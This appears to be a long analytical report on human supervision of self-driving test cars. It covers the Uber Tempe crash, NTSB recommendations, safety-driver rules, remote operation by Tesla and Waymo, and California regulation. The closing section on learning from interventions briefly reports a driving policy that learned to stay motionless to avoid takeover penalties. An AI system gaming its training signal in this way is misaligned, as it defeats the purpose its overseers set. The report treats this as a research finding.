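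*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, questions whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone, to respond instantly in such a situation. That would be a good defence for a driver who was watching and had half a second to react, but it is weaker for Vasquez because she had been looking down for 5 of the 6 seconds before the impact.

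### The criminal case

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County because the Maricopa office had previously worked with Uber. In a one-page letter dated 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), concluded without explanation that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She sent the case back to Maricopa County and said the collision video probably did not show accurately what had happened. She advised the police to have an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when.

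Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

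No court has decided how much of the responsibility was Uber's. The NTSB report could not settle the question, because the agency does not assign legal fault and federal law bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages. Uber shut its Tempe operation in May 2018. In 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

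### The recommendations

After its investigation, the NTSB (2019) made six safety recommendations in letters dated 11 December 2019. It can't force anyone to follow them, and it asked for replies within 90 days.

The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a formal company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation as closed on 26 April 2024, more than three years after Uber announced the sale of its self-driving division.

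The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for dealing with inattentive safety drivers, and have experts review the applications. At the time of the crash, a company testing with a person in the car did not have to apply. The state had set up an oversight committee in 2015, but it met only twice, and one member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation", according to IEEE Spectrum. By November 2019 Arizona had not changed its requirements. The NTSB also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, to urge other states to adopt the same two measures. Pennsylvania had already published guidance on testing in July 2018, and its officials said that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it.

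The remaining two recommendations went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA already invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but only 16 had done so by late 2019, when 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to require the assessments and to judge whether each one contained adequate safeguards, including monitoring of the safety driver's attention.

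NHTSA (2020) replied in March 2020. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB was still calling for a requirement that developers' safety information be available and that someone evaluate it. The NTSB states on an undated web page, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, that the self-assessments are voluntary and that NHTSA does not evaluate them.

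## Do a second person, cameras and shorter shifts make supervision reliable?

When Uber put its test cars back on public roads on 20 December 2018, each car again carried two people, whom the company now called mission specialists. The one in the driver's seat only watched the road and took over in an emergency. The one in the passenger seat logged events on the tablet and acted as a second lookout.

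The NTSB describes several other changes. A new camera tracked the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a chime sounded, and a supervisor received a report and reviewed the video. Each person could spend at most four hours of a shift in the driver's seat and had to take a break after two. Before the crash, Uber had allowed ten hours of driving, with a break after at most four and a half. The Volvo's own AEB now stayed on while the ADS drove.

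The shift rules would have made no difference in Tempe, since Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes and the NTSB ruled out tiredness. The camera, the second person and automatic emergency braking were much more relevant to what went wrong.

Uber also restricted testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, which may have improved safety more than any rule about the people in the car. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 0.7 g stops in about 26 metres from 25 mph, compared with 60 metres from 45 mph. Uber made all these changes at once, so it is impossible to tell from its later record which measure worked. The NTSB concluded only that the second person and the camera had begun to address the company's poor oversight.

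### The published rules

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to SAE International, published a best practice for in-vehicle test drivers in November 2019. AVSC (2019) recommends that drivers have held a licence for at least three years, have no serious traffic violations in the previous three years, and undergo a drug test and a criminal record check. It also recommends interviews to find people who like new technology but are not "naively confident" in it. The recommended training moves from the classroom to a closed course and then to supervised driving on public roads, with tests along the way.

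SAE International's corresponding standard is J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). The December 2020 revision incorporated much of AVSC's text, and SAE International still describes the guidance as preliminary. In July 2026 SAE International added a certificate for individual test drivers, set out in its *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026). The certificate can show an employer that a driver has the skills for the job, but not whether the driver is still paying attention hours into a shift.

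Waymo has published the most detailed account of one developer's methods. It covers fatigue more than distraction, and much of it takes the form of recommendations to other companies. The authors are Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues (2022), in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*. These are the main rules on supervision:

| | Uber before the crash | Uber from December 2018 | AVSC, 2019 | Waymo, 2022 |
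|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two | At least two in early-stage testing | Two at first; one if the driver qualifies, for certain software releases |
| Longest time driving or supervising | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat | Company sets it, in line with federal limits for other transport jobs | No fixed number |
| Breaks | 20 to 40 minutes after at most 4.5 hours | After 2 hours | 15 minutes every 2 hours, as a baseline | Whenever the driver is tired, or when a supervisor offers one |
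| Check on the driver's attention | Recordings that supervisors rarely watched | Camera, chime and report to a supervisor | Camera with live warnings, or regular review of recordings | Camera with live alerts, plus people watching by video |

AVSC acknowledges that there is no definitive research on how long a test driver's shift should be. It points to limits of 8 or 9 hours of flying for pilots, 11 hours of driving for lorry drivers with cargo, and 12 hours of work for train crews. The 11-hour limit is a poor guide to how long someone can supervise a vehicle without steering it, because lorry drivers steer throughout.

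Written rules also help only if someone enforces them. Uber already banned phones in 2018. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited how one developer, Argo AI, selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers, AVSC announced in December 2021. An audit can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but not how many hazards its drivers miss.

### What a camera can catch

Waymo learned how badly people supervise automation from a trial with Google employees in 2012 and 2013, when it was still a Google project. The employees, who had not worked on the system, used a prototype that drove itself in its lane on freeways. They had two hours of training and knew that the company was monitoring them. Even so, every participant was clearly inattentive at some point. Some used personal devices for long periods, some had microsleeps and some slept at the wheel.

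Incautious behaviour occurred in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes and 11% of those under 15 minutes. Longer sessions give people more time to behave incautiously, which probably explains much of the gap but not all of it. If the short sessions averaged 10 minutes and the long ones 45 (both assumed), and the rate of incautious behaviour were constant, it would occur in 41% of the long sessions, and fading attention may explain the rest of the gap.

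Under Waymo's framework, a camera measures the driver's eye closure, eye movement and head movement. If the software detects drowsiness or distraction, it can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light. It can also send the video to trained raters elsewhere, who score the driver on a five-step drowsiness scale. At the fourth step, the driver's eyes may close for two seconds or longer. A car at 45 mph travels 40 metres in two seconds. The raters also check drivers at intervals, and they don't know which videos the software has flagged, so the flags can't influence their scores.

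If the Tempe car had carried Uber's later camera, and its chime sounded after an assumed 3 seconds, Vasquez would have heard it 3 seconds before the impact, since she looked down 6 seconds before. She would have needed to brake within about 1.5 seconds to stop in time. With the reaction times assumed earlier, a driver does that a little less than half the time, and those times are for someone already watching the road.

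The chime would have been more useful earlier. It would have sounded during her 26.5-second look down on the previous lap, and a supervisor would have received a report. If she had behaved like this on any of her 73 earlier runs, the company could have found out weeks before the crash.

A camera is much less effective when a driver watches the road but expects the car to cope. In Volvo's track experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 28% still hit the obstacle. Favaro and colleagues cite this work and conclude that driver assessments should include whether the driver understands the need to act, which is harder to measure than gaze.

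### How much does a second observer add?

Waymo's safety drivers, whom it calls autonomous specialists, have given the company several reasons not to rely on a colleague in the passenger seat. The passenger faces forward and can't see the driver's face clearly. Drivers took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague, and passengers were reluctant to report someone they liked. Some drivers timed their extra breaks to suit the other person. Drivers also assumed they were fine until the other person spoke up, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

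These findings come from early investigations and listening sessions, and Waymo gives no numbers for them. Waymo also saves money if one person is enough. But the problems are plausible, and a simple calculation can show how much they might matter.

Suppose each person misses 10% of hazards. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But some hazards are hard for anyone to see, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat, and both people may trust the software to handle the same situation. One way to allow for this is to say that a fraction β of each person's misses has a cause that makes the other person miss too. If p is each person's miss rate, then

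$$P(\text{both miss})=\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, this comes to 0.02 + 0.08², or about 2.6%. These are the results for other assumed values of β, with p still at 10%:

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Hazards both people miss | Improvement over one person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 times |
| 10% | 1.8% | 5.5 times |
| 20% | 2.6% | 3.8 times |
| 50% | 5.3% | 1.9 times |
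| 100% | 10% | none |

A third observer would hardly help at β = 20%, because separate lapses account for only 0.64 of the 2.64 percentage points. The other 2 points come from shared lapses and would remain however many people were in the car.

The formula can also account for people who relax because they have company. With β at 20%, if company raises each person's miss rate from 10% to 15%, the pair misses 4.4% of hazards. Diffusion of responsibility can therefore remove much of the benefit of a second person, but each person would have to miss about 27% of hazards before the pair did worse than one careful driver.

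A passenger who is also logging events will probably miss more hazards than the driver, since people monitor automation less well when they have another task. If the driver misses 10% of hazards and the passenger 40%, with the same 2 percentage points of shared misses, the pair misses about 5%, so adding the passenger only halves the driver's misses.

All of this assumes that the passenger can act on a hazard as fast as the driver, but a passenger without pedals has to warn the driver first. If the passenger takes 1.5 seconds to notice and speak, and the driver takes another second to brake (both assumed), the response takes 2.5 seconds, slightly longer than the time a driver coming out of the bend in Tempe had, which was about 2.4 seconds.

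The passenger should be much better at stopping long lapses. A colleague in the Tempe car would have had 19 minutes to ask Vasquez to put the phone away. The NTSB likewise described the second person as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities, as well as another way to detect a hazard.

### Two people in cockpits and locomotive cabs

For decades, airlines have relied on two pilots watching each other, but this sometimes fails because the same thing distracts both of them. In October 2009 the two pilots of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew more than 100 miles past their destination, Minneapolis, while using their laptops and discussing a new crew-scheduling system. Air traffic controllers could not reach them for over an hour. The pilots realised their mistake only when a flight attendant called to ask about the arrival.

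Railways have had similar failures. In January 1987 a Conrail crew ran past signals near Chase, Maryland, and into the path of an Amtrak train, and 16 people died. The brakeman was no safeguard because he had been smoking marijuana with the engineer, and someone had disabled a warning whistle in the cab by taping over it.

These cases don't show how often a second person helps, because a pilot who points out a colleague's mistake in time rarely makes the news. Laboratory studies provide better evidence. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, affects teams as well as individuals. When the US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person crew rule for trains in 2016, it acknowledged that it had no reliable data on whether one-person crews were more or less safe.

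Neither job is quite like a safety driver's. Airline pilots in cruise usually have minutes to sort out a problem, so one pilot has time to notice the other's mistake and talk about it. In a test car, a spoken warning may take all the time available.

### Breaks, drills and a separate brake

Breaks address both tiredness and the vigilance decrement, but each needs a different schedule. In Mackworth's clock experiments, a half-hour break restored detection completely, but most of the decline had come in the first half-hour. If safety drivers follow the same pattern, a break after two hours comes about an hour and a half too late. Two qualified people could swap seats every 30 minutes, which would at least change the task, but none of the rules in the table requires this.

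Waymo gives drivers small tasks when they have had nothing to do for a while. A voice may ask about the driving conditions, and the driver answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. A missed answer can trigger a second question, and another miss can lead to a call from support staff or an order to pull over. Drivers may ignore any question if the road needs their attention. Favaro and colleagues cite research in which such tasks improved drivers' performance and mental state, but only briefly. A quick answer shows that the driver is awake, but not that they would notice if the car failed to detect a cyclist.

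Fault-injection drills are meant to prepare drivers who don't expect a failure or haven't practised responding to one. The test team deliberately degrades the system or puts it in a situation beyond its abilities, and the driver has to take over. AVSC recommends these drills on a closed course and says test teams should never run fault-injection evaluations on public roads.

Limiting fault drills to a test track is sensible, but it removes some of the benefit. In the gauge-monitoring experiment by Parasuraman's group, people whose automation varied in reliability caught more of its failures while they were working with it. A test-track drill may not keep a driver expecting faults a month later, in the fourth hour of an uneventful shift.

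A separate braking system shares fewer causes of failure with the driver than a second person does, because boredom doesn't affect it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of braking technology as Uber's XC90s. The car avoided a crossing adult pedestrian at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), well above Uber's own 25 mph limit in Pittsburgh.

Suppose automatic emergency braking (AEB) fails to prevent 20% of the collisions that the people in the car miss. One driver with AEB then lets through 10% × 20%, or 2%, slightly fewer than the 2.6% for two people without it. Two people with AEB let through about 0.5%. The 20% could be far too low for a pedestrian in the dark, and AEB doesn't stop a car from steering off the road. Still, all of Uber's Volvos already had AEB, while a second person would have added wages.

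### Why companies go back to one person

Putting a second person in each car doubles the staff needed. At the time of the crash, Uber had 40 test cars and 254 safety drivers in Tempe. If each driver spent 40 hours a week in a car, which is a generous assumption, they could keep about 30 cars on the road around the clock in pairs, or all 40 alone with people to spare. Uber gave more cars and simpler logging as its reasons for switching from two people per car to one in 2017.

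Waymo replaces the second person with more checks on the driver. New specialists start in pairs, and their employers assess them before they drive alone. Drivers who often show signs of fatigue get another assessment before they can drive alone. The camera, remote raters, in-car questions and flexible breaks apply to solo drivers as well as pairs.

The remote raters can probably judge drowsiness better than a passenger can, because they see the driver's face. One rater could also check several cars. But the raters watch the driver rather than the street, so if an alert driver misses a pedestrian, nobody else is there to notice.

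AVSC recommends two people only for early-stage testing, although it also warns that drivers must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. SAE similarly suggests in J3018 that drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training. Favaro and colleagues object because they expect fatigue and complacency to become harder to manage as better software gives the driver less to do.

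Removing the second person can still be reasonable if the software has improved enough. With assumed figures, if the software makes a dangerous error every 100 hours and a pair misses 2.6% of them, one error gets past the crew about every 3,800 hours. If the software improves to one error every 1,000 hours, a lone driver so complacent that they miss 20% lets one through every 5,000 hours. The car is then safer than it was with two people, even though the lone driver is a worse supervisor.

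To use this argument, a company has to know how often its software makes dangerous errors, and it learns much of that from the people in the car. If a lone driver doesn't notice that the car is passing too close to a cyclist, the driver won't take over or log the error. The software then looks safer than it is, and the company has more reason to think that one person is enough.

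## What changes when the supervisor is outside the driver's seat?

After cutting a two-person crew to one, a company can move the remaining person to the passenger seat, a car behind, or an office in another city. Each move takes away some of the supervisor's view, controls or time to intervene.

| Supervisor | What the person can see | What the person can command | How late the command arrives |
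|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The road, directly | Steering and brakes | About 1.5 s after a visible fault, for an alert driver |
| Monitor in the passenger seat | Nearly the same | Only what the company fits on that side, such as a stop button | About the same, but usually no steering |
| Person in a following car | The back of the test car and part of the road ahead of it | At most a stop by radio | Later, because the test car may hide the hazard |
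| Remote driver | Camera video, a fraction of a second old | Steering, brakes and accelerator, within set limits | Reaction time plus network delay, once connected |
| Remote assistant | Camera views, after the ADS sends a request | Advice or permission, which the ADS may reject | Seconds |

### Beside the driver's seat, or behind the car

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025).

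A monitor in the passenger seat feels the car brake and sees almost everything a safety driver sees, but can't reach the controls properly. BMW's safety driver could work from that seat because the car had a second set of pedals. Without pedals, and with nobody at the wheel to warn, a monitor needs at least a button that stops the car. The button would help if the car failed to slow for a parked van, but not if it swerved at 45 mph and reached the lane line in 0.8 seconds. On a motorway, a sudden stop may also cause a crash.

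In January 2026, Tesla began carrying customers in Austin without a monitor in the car. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reported that an observer had filmed another Model Y following one of these cars. The observer thought Tesla was using the second car for validation, but nobody had officially confirmed its purpose.

A supervisor in a following car is poorly placed to prevent a crash. At 45 mph, an assumed two-second gap puts the car 40 metres behind the robotaxi. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of the robotaxi, the supervisor is 60 metres away with the robotaxi in between, and may not know of the danger until the robotaxi brakes or fails to brake. The supervisor is more useful after the robotaxi has stopped, when they can walk up to it, see what is wrong and perhaps drive it away.

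The customer can't fill the gap either. BGR reported that the software ignores a passenger who pulls on the steering wheel.

### Remote driving

Remote driving means that a person elsewhere steers and brakes the vehicle. The best public descriptions of it come from letters that seven developers, including Aurora (2026), Tesla and Waymo, wrote in reply to a February 2026 inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey.

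Tesla's letter calls remote driving a last resort after every other command has failed. Remote staff can first reboot the system, change the destination or nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards. They can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The software also checks the quality of the connection and the state of the car before accepting commands. Staff wait for the software to assign them a request for help, and don't choose which cars to watch.

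These limits make sense given the delay. Video takes time to reach the operator, and the command takes time to go back. If the two add up to 0.3 seconds, the car covers

$$20.1\ \text{m/s}\times0.3\ \text{s}\approx6\ \text{metres}$$

at 45 mph before the operator's reaction time even counts. With the 1.5-second reaction and hard braking assumed earlier, the stopping distance rises from 60 metres to 66. At 10 mph the same delay costs only 1.3 metres.

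Delay is a bigger problem for steering than for braking. In the earlier example of a steering fault at 45 mph, a driver had to start correcting within 0.55 seconds to stay in the lane. A delay of 0.3 seconds would leave 0.25 seconds, less than the fastest participant in BMW's experiment needed.

The delay between car and remote operator varies widely among developers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Markey's office, collects the figures, nearly all of them one-way. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds on average and 500 at worst. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from car to operator and 80 back. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. The senator's staff cite research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, so Motional's 380-millisecond round trip would be too slow for it. But Motional doesn't drive its cars remotely, and the staff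 found no research on how much delay makes remote advice dangerous.

Connecting an operator probably takes much longer than sending the signal. If an operator takes five seconds to accept a request and look at the scene, a car at 45 mph travels about 100 metres in that time.

### Tesla's record in Austin and elsewhere

Tesla was slow to remove its monitors. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* reported that an independent tracker had found at most eight cars without monitors in Austin, only about four of them still in use. By August, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

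Tesla then added the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, in September. On 25 October the Texas registry listed 463 of them (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercabs take over Austin's F1 weekend*, 2026). Public rides in Cybercabs spread to Dallas on 19 November (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026). If a Cybercab gets stuck, nobody can climb in and drive it, so remote driving matters more than it did for the Model Y.

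Developers must report to NHTSA crashes that happen while an automated driving system is driving. Tesla kept the descriptions of its crashes secret until May 2026, when it released all 17. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that the automation was not at fault in most of them. But in two of the 17, a remote operator was driving.

In July 2025 a monitor in Austin asked for help because the car would not move forward. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a curb into a metal fence. The monitor had minor injuries, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* (2026). In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a barricade at a construction site. Neither car had passengers.

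Three more crashes followed. Electrek (2026) found that the third, in Houston, was the first in which Tesla listed the driver as remote on the federal form. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* summarises all five. The last column shows how far the car would travel during an assumed 0.3-second delay.

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | Distance in 0.3 s |
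|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence, after a curb | 8 mph | 1.1 m |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph | 1.2 m |
| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump | – | – |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph | 5 cm |
| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster in an alley | 1 mph | 13 cm |

In both August crashes, the car was squeezing through a narrow gap, and an operator who sees the gap only through cameras may well misjudge the clearance. A person in the driver's seat could lean over, get out and look, or ask someone on the pavement to wave the car through. Network delay can't be the main explanation, since the few centimetres the car moves during the delay would matter only if the operator had left almost no margin.

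A human monitor was also on board in the July 2025 crash and did not prevent it. Assuming the car accelerated at 1.5 m/s², it reached 8 mph in 2.4 seconds and about 4 metres. The monitor had that long to realise that the remote operator they had just asked to take over was making a mistake. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitors behind the wheel in the first two crashes. If that is right, it is odd that they asked a remote operator to drive.

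The number of crashes with a remote operator driving was still five in late November, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of Tesla. By then Tesla's robotaxis had 43 crash reports, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written partly by AI. Remote operators were therefore driving in about 12% of the crashes, although they presumably drove far less than 1% of the distance.

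That comparison is unfair to the operators, because they drive only when the software cannot proceed, often in a difficult spot. A fair measure would be crashes per remote drive, but Tesla does not publish the number of remote drives. Assuming 50 metres per drive, the operators would have crashed once every 10 kilometres if there had been 1,000 drives, which would be terrible, or once every 1,000 kilometres if there had been 100,000, which might be tolerable for manoeuvres in alleys.

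Tesla's safety report of 21 October 2026 counted no injuries in more than 3.11 million miles without monitors, according to AutoGuide. Infobae's *En video* (2026) gives 3.3 million miles, compared with over 271 million for Waymo by June. Even if Tesla's count is complete, a system that averages about one injury per million miles could still have none in 3.11 million miles.

### Remote assistance

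Remote assistance leaves the ADS in control. A person elsewhere gives advice or permission, and the ADS acts on it if it can find a safe way to do so.

In the process Waymo's letter describes, the ADS sends a request when it meets an ambiguous scene, such as an obstacle it may need to drive around, and keeps driving or waits. The software passes the request to an agent with the right certification, who answers a question or suggests a path. The ADS can reject the suggestion, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for another car. Waymo wrote that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the ADS resolves the great majority of requests before one arrives. It also wrote that these requests are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time.

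Waymo has a tool for moving a car. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team may use it. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, the team can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

The other developers describe similar limits. May Mobility's assistants have no access to steering or brakes. Aurora's trucks must stay safe even if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before requesting help, and an assistant may then approve the car's plan or suggest another. In 2022 about 90% of Motional's remote interactions involved getting past unusual stationary obstacles. Better lane-changing software has cut that share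 to about 6%, although the total number of requests may not have fallen.

Requests reach an assistant as alerts, so the vigilance decrement matters much less than it does for a safety driver. However, the assistant knows nothing about what happened before the request.

With remote assistance, the ADS determines when to request help and whether to follow the response. If it does not detect that anything is wrong, it sends no request, so remote assistance does not protect against the mistakes that a safety driver is there to catch.

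The ADS can also follow wrong advice from a remote assistant. Markey's staff describe an NTSB investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven developers had assured the senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's system may have checked only whether the path was free of obstacles, which would not catch a breach of the school-bus law. In any case, an onboard check can catch only the hazards it recognises, and the car had presumably requested help because it could not interpret the scene.

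### One person for many cars

Remote staff are much cheaper than safety drivers because one person can serve several cars, but two cars may need that person at once.

Suppose one operator serves ten cars, each of which needs help 2% of the time (assumed), independently of the others. When one car needs help, the chance that at least one of the other nine does too is

$$1-0.98^9\approx17\%$$

About one request in six would come while another car also needed help. The chance that two or more of the ten cars need help at any given moment is lower, about 1.6%, because usually none of them does. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars. Under the same assumptions, that ratio would cut the share of overlapping requests from 17% to 4%.

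Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each agent had a fixed group of 43 cars, a request would compete with another 57% of the time. But Waymo's agents serve the whole fleet as a pool, and on the assumed figures the fleet would need 60 agents at a time on average and more than 70 only about 9% of the time.

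None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars need help, but Waymo's staffing suggests a rough ceiling. On average, its 70 agents can help at most 2.3% of its 3,000 cars at once, or 4.7% of the cars on the road if only half are in use.

All of this assumes the cars need help at unrelated times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Assuming each stop needed two minutes of an agent's time, 70 agents would have needed about 45 minutes to handle them, with nobody left for any other city. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo has since updated its software to handle blackouts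 better.

### Cruise and California's rules

The collision that most damaged public trust in driverless cars in California involved Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Before the collision, in August 2023, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine, and the company had agreed with the California DMV to halve its fleet.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw them into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved off again and dragged them 20 feet (6 metres).

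The Assembly's account does not describe remote staff taking any part in the decision to move. Assuming the car averaged 5 mph, the dragging took less than three seconds, too short for someone to receive an alert, understand the video and send a command. A remote assistant could have helped only if the car had stayed where it was until a person had looked at the scene. Requiring cars to wait for this check after any collision would be sensible and would not depend on a fast network.

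The actions of people at Cruise mattered more in what followed. The DMV withdrew the company's driverless permits after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

California's legislature passed a law in 2024 after complaints from San Francisco's public-safety officials, and the DMV incorporated it into its April 2026 rules. The rules define a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who performs part or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant gives information or advice, or sets a new goal, but does not drive.

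Remote drivers and remote assistants must both have a valid licence and training for their task. A foreign licence counts, which matters to Waymo because about half of its agents work in the Philippines. The Assembly's overview also lists three years of driving experience and a record free of negligent-operator points among the requirements for remote operators. The company must tell the DMV who its assistants are, and if it uses remote driving, it must specify for which tasks and in what circumstances. Both kinds of staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from police or firefighters.

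Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period. Remote drivers of cars have no such limit, and the overview mentions no limit on network delay or on the number of cars per person.

Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. The rule would have helped the San Francisco dispatchers in the blackout, but it can't prevent a collision, because a car at 45 mph travels 600 metres in 30 seconds.

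The rules replaced disengagement reports with several others, including one for immobilisations. An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that starts moving again on a remote assistant's advice doesn't count. The reports will therefore show where remote assistance failed, but not how often companies depend on it.

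### Do remote staff prevent collisions?

The evidence suggests that remote staff restart vehicles that have stopped or failed to select a maneuver, and seldom prevent an imminent collision. In at least three of Tesla's five crashes under remote operators, the car had stopped and was in no danger of hitting anything until the operator drove it. In San Francisco in 2023, the Cruise car stopped and moved again without effective human supervision. In the school-bus case, a remote assistant contributed to the violation.

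AutoGuide describes another case from September 2026. A Cybercab with a passenger on board drove over a raised concrete edge in a car park, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off a curb at up to 3 mph. An attentive safety driver would have had time to stop a car moving that slowly, but nobody could do so remotely.

These cases are a biased sample because NHTSA's crash data leave out collisions that remote operators prevented. The design of the systems is better evidence, since Tesla's operators can't take control of a car moving faster than 2 mph and Waymo's agents see a car only after it requests help. A remote assistant might still prevent a slow collision by telling a hesitating car to stay put, and this may happen every day without anyone publishing it.

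The vehicle therefore has to keep itself safe whether or not anyone is connected. It has to brake for hazards without remote input, detect when the link has failed and find somewhere safe to stop. Stopping does not always end the danger, though. California's immobilisation reports must state whether the car was on railway tracks or in the way of an emergency vehicle, and the Cruise car did its worst damage while moving off after it had stopped. A remote person can contribute most by choosing what to do after a stop, because a few seconds' delay is often acceptable then.

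Nobody has yet shown that a newly trained policy can meet these conditions. According to AutoGuide, Tesla still tests some Cybercabs with a steering wheel and a person behind it in places where it has no permit for driverless operation. One of them crashed on a Philadelphia highway in September 2026 at 53 mph, more than five times Tesla's speed limit for remote operators.

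## What can a driving policy learn from takeovers?

When a safety driver steers a test car round a parked van that the policy was about to hit, the driver prevents one collision, but the policy will make the same mistake next time unless the learning program trains on the takeover. A takeover used for training is called an intervention. Most algorithms that learn from interventions need no reward formula, which is a large part of their appeal because good reward formulas for driving are hard to write. Huang and colleagues cite a survey in which 89% of expert practitioners called their own reward design suboptimal.

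### What the program records

At every step, the program stores the state s, the policy's proposed action a_n, and the next state s′. During a takeover, it also stores the safety driver's action a_h. The policy keeps proposing actions while the person drives, so a three-second takeover at ten steps a second gives 30 pairs of actions, each pair for the same state.

For the van, the record shows that the person rejected driving straight on, when the person did so, and that the person steered left instead. The program also has a much longer record of steps in which the person did nothing, which may or may not mean approval. Algorithms differ mainly in how much of this they use:

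| Method | The policy's rejected action | The person's action | Steps without a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode, as Wayve did | Stops the reward | Not used | Earn reward |
| RLIF | Brings a penalty | Kept as ordinary driving data | Bring no penalty |
| DAgger | Not used | Copied | Copied, with the expert's action as the label |
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Copied | Discarded |
| Intervention-weighted regression | Not used | Copied, with extra weight | Copied |
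| HACO, HAIM-DRL | Lowers its value and adds a cost | Raises its value | Used to spread values |
| Proxy value propagation, H-DSAC | Value set to −1 | Value set to +1 | Used to spread values |

### A takeover as a penalty

RLIF (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the policy a penalty when a person steps in and nothing otherwise, then trains it with ordinary reinforcement learning to avoid the penalty. The person only has to recognise when something is going wrong and does not need to drive well.

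A takeover penalty can also teach the policy to do nothing. In one of their simulator experiments, Huang and colleagues gave the policy a fixed penalty of 1 for each takeover. The car learned to stay where it started and reached its destination in 2% of test runs, compared with 85% for their full method. The researchers suspect that people's late reactions put the penalty on the wrong actions, though a stationary car is also unlikely to prompt takeovers.

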